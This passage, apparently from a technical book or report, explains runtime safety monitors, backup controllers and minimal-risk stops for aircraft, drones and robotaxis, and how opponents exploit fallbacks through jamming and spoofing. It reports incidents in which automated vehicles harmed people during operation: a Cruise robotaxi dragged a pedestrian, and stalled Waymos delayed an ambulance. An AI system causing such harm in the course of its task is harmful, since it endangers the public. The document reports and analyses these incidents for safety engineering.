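After the backup brings the machine out of danger, the monitor needs a rule for when to return control to the main controller. If it does so as soon as the machine re-enters the safe set, the main controller may immediately push it out again. The resulting rapid switching, called chatter, wears out motors and valves. It can also make the machine unstable even if each controller would keep it stable by itself, because each one can undo the other's corrections.

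A common remedy is to use different thresholds for switching to the backup and switching back. Nesti and colleagues tested this on a real pendulum that a small neural network balanced upright by moving an arm underneath it. They calculated an instability index from the angles and speeds of the arm and pendulum. The index is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup can certainly recover. The monitor switched to the backup when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network only after the index fell to 0.1. When an experimenter pushed the pendulum hard, the backup brought it back to balance and the network then resumed control.

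The switching rule requires predicting the pendulum's next state, but their monitor tested its current state instead. They had little time to compute a prediction because the network alone could take 3.98 ms of a 4 ms control cycle. They judged the shortcut acceptable because they had deliberately underestimated the recoverable region, and it caused no failures in their experiments. However, because of the shortcut, the proof behind the rule does not fully cover their system.

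The monitor can also avoid an abrupt switch by blending the two controllers' commands. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested this on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Their system, Guardrails, simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as a level 180-degree turn, and finds the smallest safety margin *h* along the way. It then calculates

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e^(−βh),

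where β sets how early the backup starts to have an influence. If β were 0.01 per metre, for example, the backup's share would be 5 per cent with a margin of 300 metres, 37 per cent at 100 metres and 90 per cent at 10 metres. When no margin remains, the backup has full control.

In September 2024 a test pilot tried to break the limits that Guardrails was enforcing, including an altitude floor of 5,700 metres and a ceiling of 6,900 metres. Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 tests. In the g-force test, however, the aircraft briefly exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because its control surfaces took time to respond to the corrected command. Designers would therefore have to set the enforced g-force limit slightly below the true one.

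### Monitors for learned controllers

These monitors are well suited to neural networks, which can perform well in tests and then fail on unfamiliar inputs. Nesti and colleagues also built a small wheeled rover that a neural network steered along a corridor. The network ran on an ordinary operating system with internet access. The monitor and backup ran on the same board but in an isolated part, which had no internet access and used a laser scanner to measure distances.

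As the rover approached a wall or obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped it. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the rover triggered a stop within its 100 ms cycle. The experimenters also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover swerved more than usual, but the monitor kept reducing its speed and it reached the end of the corridor. The test shows the value of isolating the monitor, although the simulated attacker changed only the speed, not the laser data.

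The experimenters had to accept less protection at the sides because the corridor was about 2 metres wide. Larger side zones would have repeatedly stopped the rover for walls it was not going to hit. The experimenters relied on the network's normal top speed of 1 m/s, which is slow enough for the smaller zones.

Overriding a learned controller does not always improve safety. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) simulated city airspace with about 65 delivery drones per run. A learned controller adjusted each drone's speed to keep it at least 100 metres from the others. The simulation falsified the drones' satellite position readings by up to 60 metres and their speed readings by up to 2 m/s, using the errors that best concealed a coming conflict.

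Zongo and Wei compared two monitors that calculated the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the false data. One used a safety formula to check the controller's command against that situation and replaced the command if it failed. The other gave the controller that situation as input and let it choose the response.

| Corruption of the navigation data | Near-collisions per run, no monitor | Near-collisions per run, corrected inputs |
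|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Half | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Full | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average of all levels tested | 0.24 | 0.02 |

Correcting the inputs prevented most near-collisions when the navigation data was false, but caused some when it was accurate. Replacing the commands produced no measurable improvement, even at a setting where the monitor overrode nearly every decision. Zongo and Wei explain that their safety formula covered only the next second, while the controller had learned manoeuvres that take many seconds, so the overrides disrupted them.

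This result is stronger evidence against short-sighted monitors than against Simplex. The overriding monitor could only choose between slowing down, holding speed and speeding up for the next second, and had no complete recovery manoeuvre like the pull-up in Auto GCAS. Zongo and Wei acknowledge that correcting the inputs also has a disadvantage for certification, because safety still depends on a learned controller whose responses nobody has verified.

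A monitor that prevents every collision may still leave the machine unable to do its job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most driving monitors check for collisions and for leaving the road, but not whether the vehicle can still reach its remaining checkpoints within its budget.

### Flying with a rotor missing

A backup controller can fail if the machine no longer responds to commands as it did when engineers verified the controller. After physical damage, the machine may need a different control law, the rule that turns measurements into motor commands. In reconfigurable control, the machine identifies what has broken and switches to a control law that suits the parts still working.

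A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, must give up some control to keep flying after one rotor fails. It normally adjusts the four rotor speeds to control its lift, forward tilt, sideways tilt and heading. Two rotors turn clockwise and two anticlockwise, so their twisting effects on the body cancel. If one rotor stops, the three remaining speeds can't control all four quantities independently. *Upset Recovery Control for Quadrotors Subjected to a Complete Rotor Failure* (2020) describes the established solution in its review of earlier work, which is to stop controlling the heading. The drone then spins continuously but can still hold its height and position.

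The spin also helps keep the drone level. With one rotor gone, the drone can correct a tilt in one direction but not in the opposite one. *Fault Tolerant Control of Multirotor UAV for Piloted Outdoor Flights* (2020) explains that the uncorrected tilt keeps changing direction as the body turns, so the errors cancel over a full rotation.

*Nonlinear MPC for Quadrotor Fault-Tolerant Control* (2021) reports experiments in which a hovering quadrotor lost a rotor, stayed in place and settled into a steady spin within two seconds. The experimenters triggered the failure by hand and the quadrotor had no onboard fault detector, so the two seconds do not include the time a drone would need to detect the failure itself.

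*Uniform Passive Fault-Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter* (2022) presents a single control law that avoids that delay because it needs no information about the fault. In outdoor flights, its quadrotor could still control its position after losing one, two or three rotors. It spun about 3.7 times a second with one rotor missing and about six times a second with two neighbouring rotors missing. After losing one rotor, it also overshot its target position by up to 10 metres, which could make it hit a building in a street, though it might be harmless over a field. The remaining rotors soon reached their maximum thrust, so the drone had little power left to cope with a gust or a heavy load.

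An adaptive controller can also conflict with a monitor. If the monitor overrides a command, the aircraft does not respond as the controller predicted, and the controller may compensate as though the aircraft had a fault. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) combines a learned adaptive controller with a monitor that intervenes only when the aircraft would otherwise exceed its roll or pitch limits. The design prevents the conflict by removing the effect of each override from the error that the learned part corrects.

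Damage changes the safe set too. If a car's brakes lose half their power, the distance at which the fast monitor must act rises from 39 metres to 73. A monitor that simulates recoveries is easier to adjust than one with a precalculated boundary, because it only needs a new braking value. But it needs that value before the next emergency, so the car has to detect the damage during ordinary driving.

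### What the monitor takes for granted

The proof behind the switching rule applies only if the real machine behaves like the model in the monitor. If the monitor assumes 6 m/s² of braking and acts 39 metres from the obstacle, but ice reduces the braking to 3 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s (51 km/h), even though the monitor and the backup both worked as designed. Engineers can have the monitor allow for a range of conditions, but it then has to act earlier on dry roads as well. Simulations of long recoveries are also less reliable, because small errors grow along the predicted path.

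The monitor also depends on its input data. A Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026, before the air force had fitted its older jets with Auto GCAS. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) quotes a former F-16 instructor who warned against blaming the crash on the lack of Auto GCAS. The system takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer, he said, so it could not have acted if that computer had failed. Redundant sensors and computers can protect a monitor against such failures, but an opponent who feeds the same false data to all of them can still defeat the monitor.

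Finally, the backup needs a safe state that it can reach. A drone that can hover can stop in the air, and an aeroplane can circle until it runs out of fuel. A stopped car is safe only if other traffic can avoid it. The only stable state for a descending lander is on the ground, so its backup would have to complete the landing and would be much harder to keep simple.

When a machine has several backups, one may also take it out of another's safe set. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and enter a no-fly zone. If separate monitors handle the two dangers, the aircraft may avoid the ground first, as a pilot would, and enter the no-fly zone while it recovers. A combined monitor could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it takes more time and money to develop.

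## Degraded driving and the decision to stop

A car whose driving system cannot be trusted eventually has to stop. It may stop at once, or first move out of traffic, finish the trip, or keep operating under tighter limits. The best choice depends on what still works and where the car is.

### From lower speed to a stop in the lane

| Response | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with limits on speed or route | Nearly everything, at reduced performance | A second fault while carrying passengers |
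| Finish the trip, then leave service | Enough for the rest of one known route | The same, but for minutes instead of hours |
| Leave the traffic lane and stop | Brakes, steering and a view of the space beside the car | Hitting someone on the way |
| Stop in the lane | Brakes | A collision from behind, or a blocked road |

The first two responses require the car to determine how its limits have changed. A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work, such as types of road, weather and times of day. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier proposal by Colwell and others to shrink this domain after a fault. If a broken sensor shortens the car's detection range, the car may keep driving, but only where the shorter range is enough.

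Suppose a car starts braking after 0.3 seconds and slows at 6 m/s². If its sensors can detect a stationary object 100 metres ahead, it can stop in time from speeds up to 118 km/h. If a fault halves that range to 50 metres, the maximum drops to 82 km/h. That is too slow for the fast lane of a motorway but fast enough for a city street, so the car could finish its trip by another route.

The places where a car can stop also differ in safety. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, suggests ranking them, from stopping on the spot, through narrow and wide shoulders, to a car park or the front of a hospital's emergency department. A safer place usually takes longer to reach, and the car has to rely on damaged equipment until it gets there.

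### What counts as a minimal risk condition

The standard vocabulary comes from J3016, a document by the engineering body SAE International. It defines the minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The minimal risk manoeuvre is the driving that brings the car to that condition. Brettin and colleagues add that a stop counts as such a manoeuvre only if the car takes its surroundings into account. A car that brakes blindly may still stop in a good place, but only by chance.

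J3016 also sorts driving systems into levels. At level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must take over when alerted and is then responsible for reaching the minimal risk condition. At level 4, the car must handle its own failures and reach that condition itself.

According to Brettin and colleagues, ISO 21448 does not specify who or what must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. ISO 23793-1 assigns the minimal risk manoeuvre to the automated driving system, but Brettin and colleagues want a separate system that performs only this manoeuvre, much like a simple backup controller.

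Standards also leave open whether a stop in a traffic lane is good enough. J3016 lets the minimal risk condition vary with the failure and the circumstances. Smith objects that if the condition is whatever the damaged system can still manage, any car that reliably stops somewhere always achieves it. Such a car would be level 4 by definition, and level 3 would no longer be a separate category.

Smith proposes two terms instead. The *attainable* condition is the best the car can do with its driving system as it is. The *expected* condition is what a working driving system could do with the same vehicle on the same road. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane meets both standards. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car may be unable to detect whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane is then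 the best it can do, but it falls short of the expected condition because a working driving system could still have driven the vehicle to the shoulder.

Smith admits that the line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either. His distinction is still useful because it stops a manufacturer from lowering the standard by leaving out a backup.

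### When the driver is the backup

At level 3, the car may need to hand control to a person who has been reading or watching a film. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies in 2019 and found that drivers took just under three seconds on average to respond to a request to take over. In a 2017 simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds when nothing urgent was happening. Merat and colleagues reported in 2014 that drivers in their simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking the wheel.

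A car at 108 km/h travels 90 metres in three seconds and 780 metres in 26. Many faults become critical much sooner. If the steering stays straight as the car enters a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, the car drifts sideways by

v²t²/(2R) = 30² × t² ÷ 2,000 = 0.45t² metres,

which reaches one metre after about 1.5 seconds. Even an average driver would respond too late.

The driver is therefore a reasonable backup for events that the car can predict, such as the end of the stretch of road it can handle. For a sudden steering fault, the car needs redundancy that keeps it in its lane while the driver becomes aware of the situation. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, generally requires the car to give the driver at least ten seconds before it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, so the car has to be able to keep driving for that long. After a severe failure, it may start the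 manoeuvre at once.

### Pulling over with a person underneath

A robotaxi has no driver to ask for help. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.

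Leaving the lane is normally better than blocking it, but here the car should have stayed where it was. It misdiagnosed its situation, as the Schiaparelli lander did when it released its parachute, and responded in a way that would have suited a different one. Stopping and waiting would have done less harm, even if the car could not identify what it had hit.

Cruise recalled its 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision, and later admitted that it had left the dragging out of a report to the federal road-safety regulator. Regulators withdrew its permit and the company eventually ceased operations, according to a Reuters analysis in the Cyprus Mail. A car that has been hit on a motorway may well be safer on the shoulder, so this case does not show that cars should always stay put after a crash. But before moving, the car needs evidence that nobody is under or against it, which may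 be hard to get because most sensors on a car point outwards.

### San Francisco's blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including many of its traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes, however, a car asked a remote worker to confirm that it could go and waited for the answer.

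Around 5 pm these requests rose sharply and the answers slowed. Some cars stood at junctions with their hazard lights on. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Waymo (2026) later told California's regulators that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and over 96 per cent of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as congestion. A car that drove on by itself after blocking a junction for ten minutes would still count as a success in this statistic.

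*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

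These records undercount the problem, because staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. They also don't always show whether the cars or the blackout caused the harm. But two details in them qualify Waymo's account. Firefighters arriving at the burning substation at 2:20 pm had to move a Waymo out of the way, well before the surge in requests. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. Suspending the service didn't clear the streets, because the cars still had to find somewhere to park or drive back to a depot past the same dark signals.

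Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. The city had some warning from an earlier emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent a total of 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response.

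Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in its cars' questions about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole area as blacked out so that the cars ask less often. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives could not say how many extra staff it had hired for such surges. They also would not commit to connecting the cars' software to the fire department's warnings to avoid an area. A state law required operators to have, by July 2026, a hotline on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds. In August, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for a larger operating area and a new type of vehicle.

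### Remote assistance as a shared resource

A remote driver steers and brakes a car from a distance, while a remote assistant gives the car information or advice, such as a path around an obstacle, and the car's own system does the driving. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven American companies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Waymo's signals take a median of 150 milliseconds to reach its American centres and 250 to reach those abroad, but a person also needs seconds to look at the scene and reply. An assistant therefore can't prevent a collision, and Waymo does not use its assistants for that.

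What limits remote assistance in an emergency is the number of people available. The average number of busy staff is

cars × requests per car per hour × seconds per request ÷ 3,600.

If 800 cars each ask one question an hour, and each answer takes a person 30 seconds, answering them all requires 800 × 1 × 30 ÷ 3,600, or about 7 people. If each car asks every five minutes, it requires 800 × 12 × 30 ÷ 3,600 = 80 people.

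Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. At one question per car per hour, the fleet would keep 25 of them busy. That number would rise if 800 cars in one city began sending questions more often while the other 2,200 continued at the same rate.

| How often the 800 cars ask | Staff needed for the 800 | Staff needed for the other 2,200 | Total |
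|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| Every 10 minutes | 40 | 18 | 58 |
| Every 5 minutes | 80 | 18 | 98 |

With 70 people, the second case is manageable and the third is not. A queue forms, though it does not grow for ever, because a car that is waiting does not ask again. If the average wait is *w* minutes, the 800 cars ask every 5 + *w* minutes and the others every 60 + *w*. Seventy people can answer 140 questions a minute, so the queue settles when

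800/(5 + w) + 2,200/(60 + w) = 140,

which gives a wait of about 2.6 minutes. At any moment, roughly 275 of the 800 cars would be standing still, along with about 90 cars in cities where the lights were working.

The real numbers could be quite different from those in this illustration, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their cars need help. Waymo said in its letter to the senator that its cars resolve most questions before anyone answers, and at the San Francisco hearing it said it could add assistants when demand rose. Some of the 70 are specialists who deal with crashes and the police. Still, the calculation shows why a service can work well for months and then fail within an hour. Staffing based on average demand assumes that cars run into trouble independently, but a blackout is a common cause that makes hundreds of them send the same request at once.

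Waymo's marking of blacked-out areas reduces the number of questions that cars send. Halving the rate of questions in the third case would cut the load to the work of 58 people and remove the lasting queue without adding staff. But this approach only works for emergencies that someone has anticipated. An earthquake might bring down power lines, block streets and overload the mobile network at the same time, and each car would then send different questions.

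The order in which staff answer the cars also matters. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Answering the car that has waited longest doesn't help if another robotaxi is blocking it. Hurrying the staff is also risky. Markey's report describes a federal investigation which found that a Waymo had passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. The car did not reject that information, although companies say their cars reject unsafe advice.

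A more general remedy is to put a time limit on each question. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, says that Aurora's driverless lorries should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if for any reason no assistant replies. Waymo says its cars can also find a place to pull over if they lose contact. In the blackout, however, many of them still had a working link but the answers came late, so they waited where they were. According to Smith, a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not is arguably a level 3 system, because it depends on a person to reach a proper minimal risk condition.

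### Wuhan's ring roads

The Chinese company Baidu runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go. At about 9 pm on 31 March 2026, people in Wuhan began to report that its cars had stopped in the road. More than 100 stopped, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*, some of them in the middle lane of elevated ring roads with fast traffic on both sides.

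One passenger's screen showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. The doors could be opened from inside, and that passenger got out, but others were afraid to. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local media reports that some people spent nearly two hours in their cars. A stop that the car's software classes as stable can leave passengers with no safe way out.

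The police blamed a "system malfunction" and said that nobody was hurt. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news article published a hundred days later, says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot, and that several drivers ran into the back of them. This explanation fits with so many cars stopping together, but Baidu had not confirmed it. By early September, Baidu had published neither the cause nor its fixes, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

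If the account is right, losing the link did not necessarily make any of the cars unsafe to drive. Their cameras, brakes and steering presumably still worked, and a car that could continue without the link might have taken the next exit. The designers had made the cars respond to a fault in one shared system as if they could no longer see the road, so a single failure turned a hundred cars into obstacles. An attacker could also use this rule to stop a whole fleet.

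China's government suspended new permits for driverless cars in April, as The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reports, and ordered safety reviews. Some cities began issuing permits again after the reviews ended in late June, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Baidu's cars returned to Wuhan in August, but only in outlying districts with simpler traffic. This applies the first response in the table above, restricting the route, to a whole fleet.

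### Driving only where the car can stop

Several proposals from 2026 would decide in advance where a car may drive, based on how well it can cope with a failure there. Brettin and colleagues start with a car that reaches roadworks it can't handle and calls a remote driver, who steers it through. If the connection fails halfway, the remote driver can no longer stop the car safely. The automated system is outside the conditions it was designed for, so nobody can rely on it to stop safely either.

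Companies usually deal with lost connections by choosing roads with good network coverage. Brettin and colleagues consider that insufficient because the manufacturer can't control the radio masts or the load on the network. Braking in a straight line when the link drops is not enough either. Some of the group had simulated this response on an urban road with another car following, and judged it unsafe under their assumptions about braking and reaction times.

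Brettin and colleagues propose that a remotely assisted or driven car may go only where an onboard system can bring it to an adequate minimal risk condition without outside help. The safety argument then depends on that system, and the connection can fail without creating an unreasonable risk. The car would have to avoid some roadworks that a remote driver could have handled. A separate stopping system also helps only if it can perceive roadworks well enough to stop in them, which is easier than driving through them but still difficult. The paper demonstrates the rule on a worked example, so nobody yet knows how much road it would exclude.

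Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, ask what hardware a car needs for a given response. Their answer depends on the driving conditions, the fault, and whether the car must continue at reduced performance afterwards or only stop. They give each sensor a score *q* between 0 and 1 for its contribution to a task, and combine the scores as

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…

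Suppose a camera has a capability score of 0.8 and a radar 0.6, giving a combined score of 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.92. If the camera fails, the radar's 0.6 is about 65 per cent of the original capability. A manufacturer might require 80 per cent to continue driving and 50 per cent to stop. The car could then pull over using the radar alone, but would need another sensor to finish the trip.

A second test applies the same reasoning to each direction around the car. A car that keeps 65 per cent of its vision overall would pass the first test, but it would fail the second if it could not see towards the shoulder, like Smith's car after its collision with the deer. Computing, power, steering and braking must also pass if the task requires them, because the weakest required system sets the overall result.

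Ferreira and Fallahi compare costs only among designs that pass their safety tests. In their case study, the best of these was 5.55 per cent cheaper than the original, but the vehicle and all its numbers were synthetic, so that figure is weak evidence about real cars. The scores are not probabilities, and the formula leaves out causes such as fog that weaken several sensors together. The more useful result is that a company has to choose how its cars should behave after a fault before it can tell which parts are redundant.

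China is turning a similar principle into law. According to 凤凰网, a mandatory national standard that reached its final draft in June 2026 requires a driving system to carry out a reasonable response locally when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The system would not be allowed to leave the problem to a remote worker. Regulators' interpretation of "reasonable" will determine whether stopping in the middle lane of a ring road qualifies.

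All of these rules apply to one car at a time, but a hundred cars that each stop acceptably can together close a road. San Francisco has asked California to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with the size of their fleets, and to rehearse those plans with the city. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, want operators to have to get further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. Under such a rule, a company with 3,000 cars would have to show that it can still clear the streets when 800 of them need help at once.

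## How an opponent takes away time and independence

Engineers usually estimate the value of a backup or a monitor by assuming that faults occur by chance. An opponent can instead choose the faults, including which parts fail together and when, and can also reduce the time the machine has to respond. Either effect can cause failure on its own. A well-chosen fault may leave a machine unable to recover even when it has plenty of time, and a machine under attack may fail because it had no time to recognise an ordinary fault.

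### Bad luck and malice

In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham contrast Murphy's computer, which fails by bad luck, with Satan's computer, which an opponent controls and whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier, in *Security Engineering*, also uses the name Murphy's computer for one on which a program has to work despite random errors.

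One example comes from satellite television. When a customer stopped paying, the broadcaster sent a message over the air that disabled the customer's card. Pirates replaced a chip in the decoder with one that blocked this message and let everything else through. Random interference that destroyed one message in a thousand would hardly have mattered, because the broadcaster could send the message again, but the pirates' chip blocked every copy.

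Such weaknesses are hard to find even in tiny programs. Anderson and Needham studied procedures in which computers prove their identity to each other by exchanging two to five messages. A serious flaw went unnoticed for 12 years in one published procedure and for 17 years in another, which Needham had helped to design.

A made-up machine shows how much the choice of fault matters. Suppose it can suffer 1,000 different faults, all equally likely, and survives 990 of them. Against bad luck it survives 99 per cent of the time, but against an opponent who knows the other ten it never does. An opponent who doesn't know them can experiment. If each attempt picks a fault at random, the chance of having found a fatal one after 100 attempts is

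1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent,

and after 300 attempts it is about 95 per cent. The search also needs to succeed only once, because every identical machine has the same ten weaknesses.

When an opponent causes a fault can matter as much as which fault they cause. JPL's interplanetary probes went into safe mode once every 245 days on average, so the chance of an event beginning in any particular hour is only about 1 in 5,900. An opponent who could trigger safe mode at will would do it during the hour of orbit insertion.

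An opponent can also undermine redundancy by making units fail together. If two satellite-navigation receivers fail independently, each for one hour in 1,000, both are out for one hour in a million. But a jammer disables both at once by drowning out the faint satellite signals with a stronger one. During jamming, the beta factor, which is the share of failures that affect all the units together, is effectively 1, however low it was in peacetime.

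### Less time and less to go on

Scharre lists six ways in which an adversary adds to the risk of accidents: incomplete information, a faster pace, unforeseen interactions between the two sides' systems, hacking, spoofing, and "behavioral hacking", or exploiting a machine's predictable behaviour. The first two use up time. The unforeseen interactions are not chosen by anyone, and the two sides can't rehearse them because neither will show the other how its systems work. In the last three, the opponent chooses the fault.

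An opponent can reduce the time available to handle a fault and increase the time needed to diagnose it. Suppose a radar detects a missile 60 km away, flying towards it at 1,000 metres per second. The crew has 60 seconds to respond. If the missile flies low or jamming shortens the radar's range, so that the radar detects the missile at 30 km, the crew has only 30 seconds. Diagnosis also takes longer, because the crew has to consider that the data may be forged. If comparing the radar track with another source takes 40 seconds, the crew can do it with 60 seconds of warning but not with 30.

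On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report the attack to his superiors. He thought it made no sense to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. He was right, because the satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds, not launches.

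The fault was natural, but the rivalry made it far more dangerous. Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide whether to strike back. They had a hotline to Washington, but, as Scharre notes, a denial would have been worthless because the Americans would also have denied a real attack. Nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported differently, but the case shows that an adversary can deprive decision-makers of time and a trustworthy second source without taking any action.

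### When the fallback becomes the target

Safety responses are especially vulnerable to behavioural hacking because designers deliberately keep them simple and predictable. If a machine stops, lands or flies home whenever it detects a certain problem, anyone who can imitate that problem can trigger the response without damaging anything or making the protection malfunction.

An opponent who can trigger false alarms can also control how often they occur. The monitor in the earlier example, with one false alarm in 1,000 hours, was worth having as long as a needless response did less than 8.5 per cent as much harm as an accident. If an opponent provokes one false alarm every hour, that limit falls to 0.0085 per cent. The owner may then switch the monitor off, which leaves the machine exposed to real faults.

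A fallback may also be easier to attack than the normal system because it has fewer resources. Anderson and Needham describe a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to keep working at night, while its central computers were busy with other jobs. The bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card so that a cash machine could check it without contacting the bank. But nothing tied the encrypted PIN to the account number beside it. A criminal discovered that he could write someone else's account number on his own card and withdraw that person's money with his own PIN. The bank eventually gave up the offline service.

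Satellite-navigation interference has forced aircraft into their fallback as well. In April 2024, two Finnair flights to Tartu, Estonia, turned back to Helsinki because interference prevented the GPS-based approach. Turning back was the right response, and nobody was hurt, but whoever was transmitting had still closed the route. Finnair suspended it for about a month while the airport introduced an approach that did not need GPS.

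An opponent who triggers an automatic return can sometimes capture the machine as well as end its mission. Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone almost intact in December 2011. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that Iran had cut the drone's link so that it would fly home by itself, then fed it false positions so that it landed in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction, and outside specialists doubted parts of the story, so his account is weak evidence of what happened to that drone. The logic is still sound, because a machine that flies home by itself needs correct position data to get there.

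### Drones that lose their link

Jamming is routine in Ukraine. In 2023, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, and they attributed much of this loss to Russian electronic warfare.

A drone's response to a cut link depends on its type. Many camera drones sold to the public climb and fly back to their take-off point, which they find by satellite navigation. If a jammer blocks the navigation signals too, the drone cannot hold its position and drifts with the wind until it lands or crashes. The small attack drones that pilots steer through a video feed often have no automatic return and may fall when they lose the control signal. Both responses are tolerable for a hobbyist, whose link fails occasionally, but at the front they let one jammer stop every drone in the area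 that depends on the same frequencies.

Both armies have looked for drones that don't need the link, including some with software that keeps tracking a target after the pilot selects it. Scharre describes three groups of possible rules for what an armed machine may do when nobody can reach it.

| Rule after the link is lost | May it attack targets that nobody approved? | May it use lethal force to defend itself? |
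|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | No | No |
| Fail-dangerous | No | Yes, within limits |
| Fail-deadly | Yes | Yes |

"Fail-safe" has a narrower meaning for a drone than for a car, because the drone may still destroy a target that a person approved before the link failed. One example is a drone that locks on to the pilot's chosen target and flies the last few hundred metres alone.

The effect of jamming depends on which rule the drone follows. Jamming a fail-safe drone protects every target that nobody had approved in time. A fail-dangerous drone is harder to approach and capture, but someone might provoke it into firing at the wrong people. If an army uses fail-deadly drones, its enemy in effect decides when they become fully autonomous, because jamming doesn't stop an attack but prevents anyone from calling off a mistaken one.

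Scharre doubts that armies need fully autonomous attack weapons even under jamming, because someone in a nearby vehicle could approve each target over a short-range, jam-resistant link. He wrote this in 2016, before small, cheap drones dominated a major war, and a crewed vehicle close to the front is now much harder to protect.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The United States and its allies deployed about 60 Patriot batteries for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The batteries were meant to shoot down ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar. They shot down friendly aircraft twice.

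In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an identification signal, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically with a code, and received no reply. The crew fired, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado.

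Several protections had failed together:

- The Tornado's encrypted identification system was not answering, most likely because its power supply had failed in a way that triggered no warning in the cockpit.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted system that all coalition aircraft used.
- The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, so it was broad enough to fit a descending aircraft.
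- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had little idea what else was in the sky.

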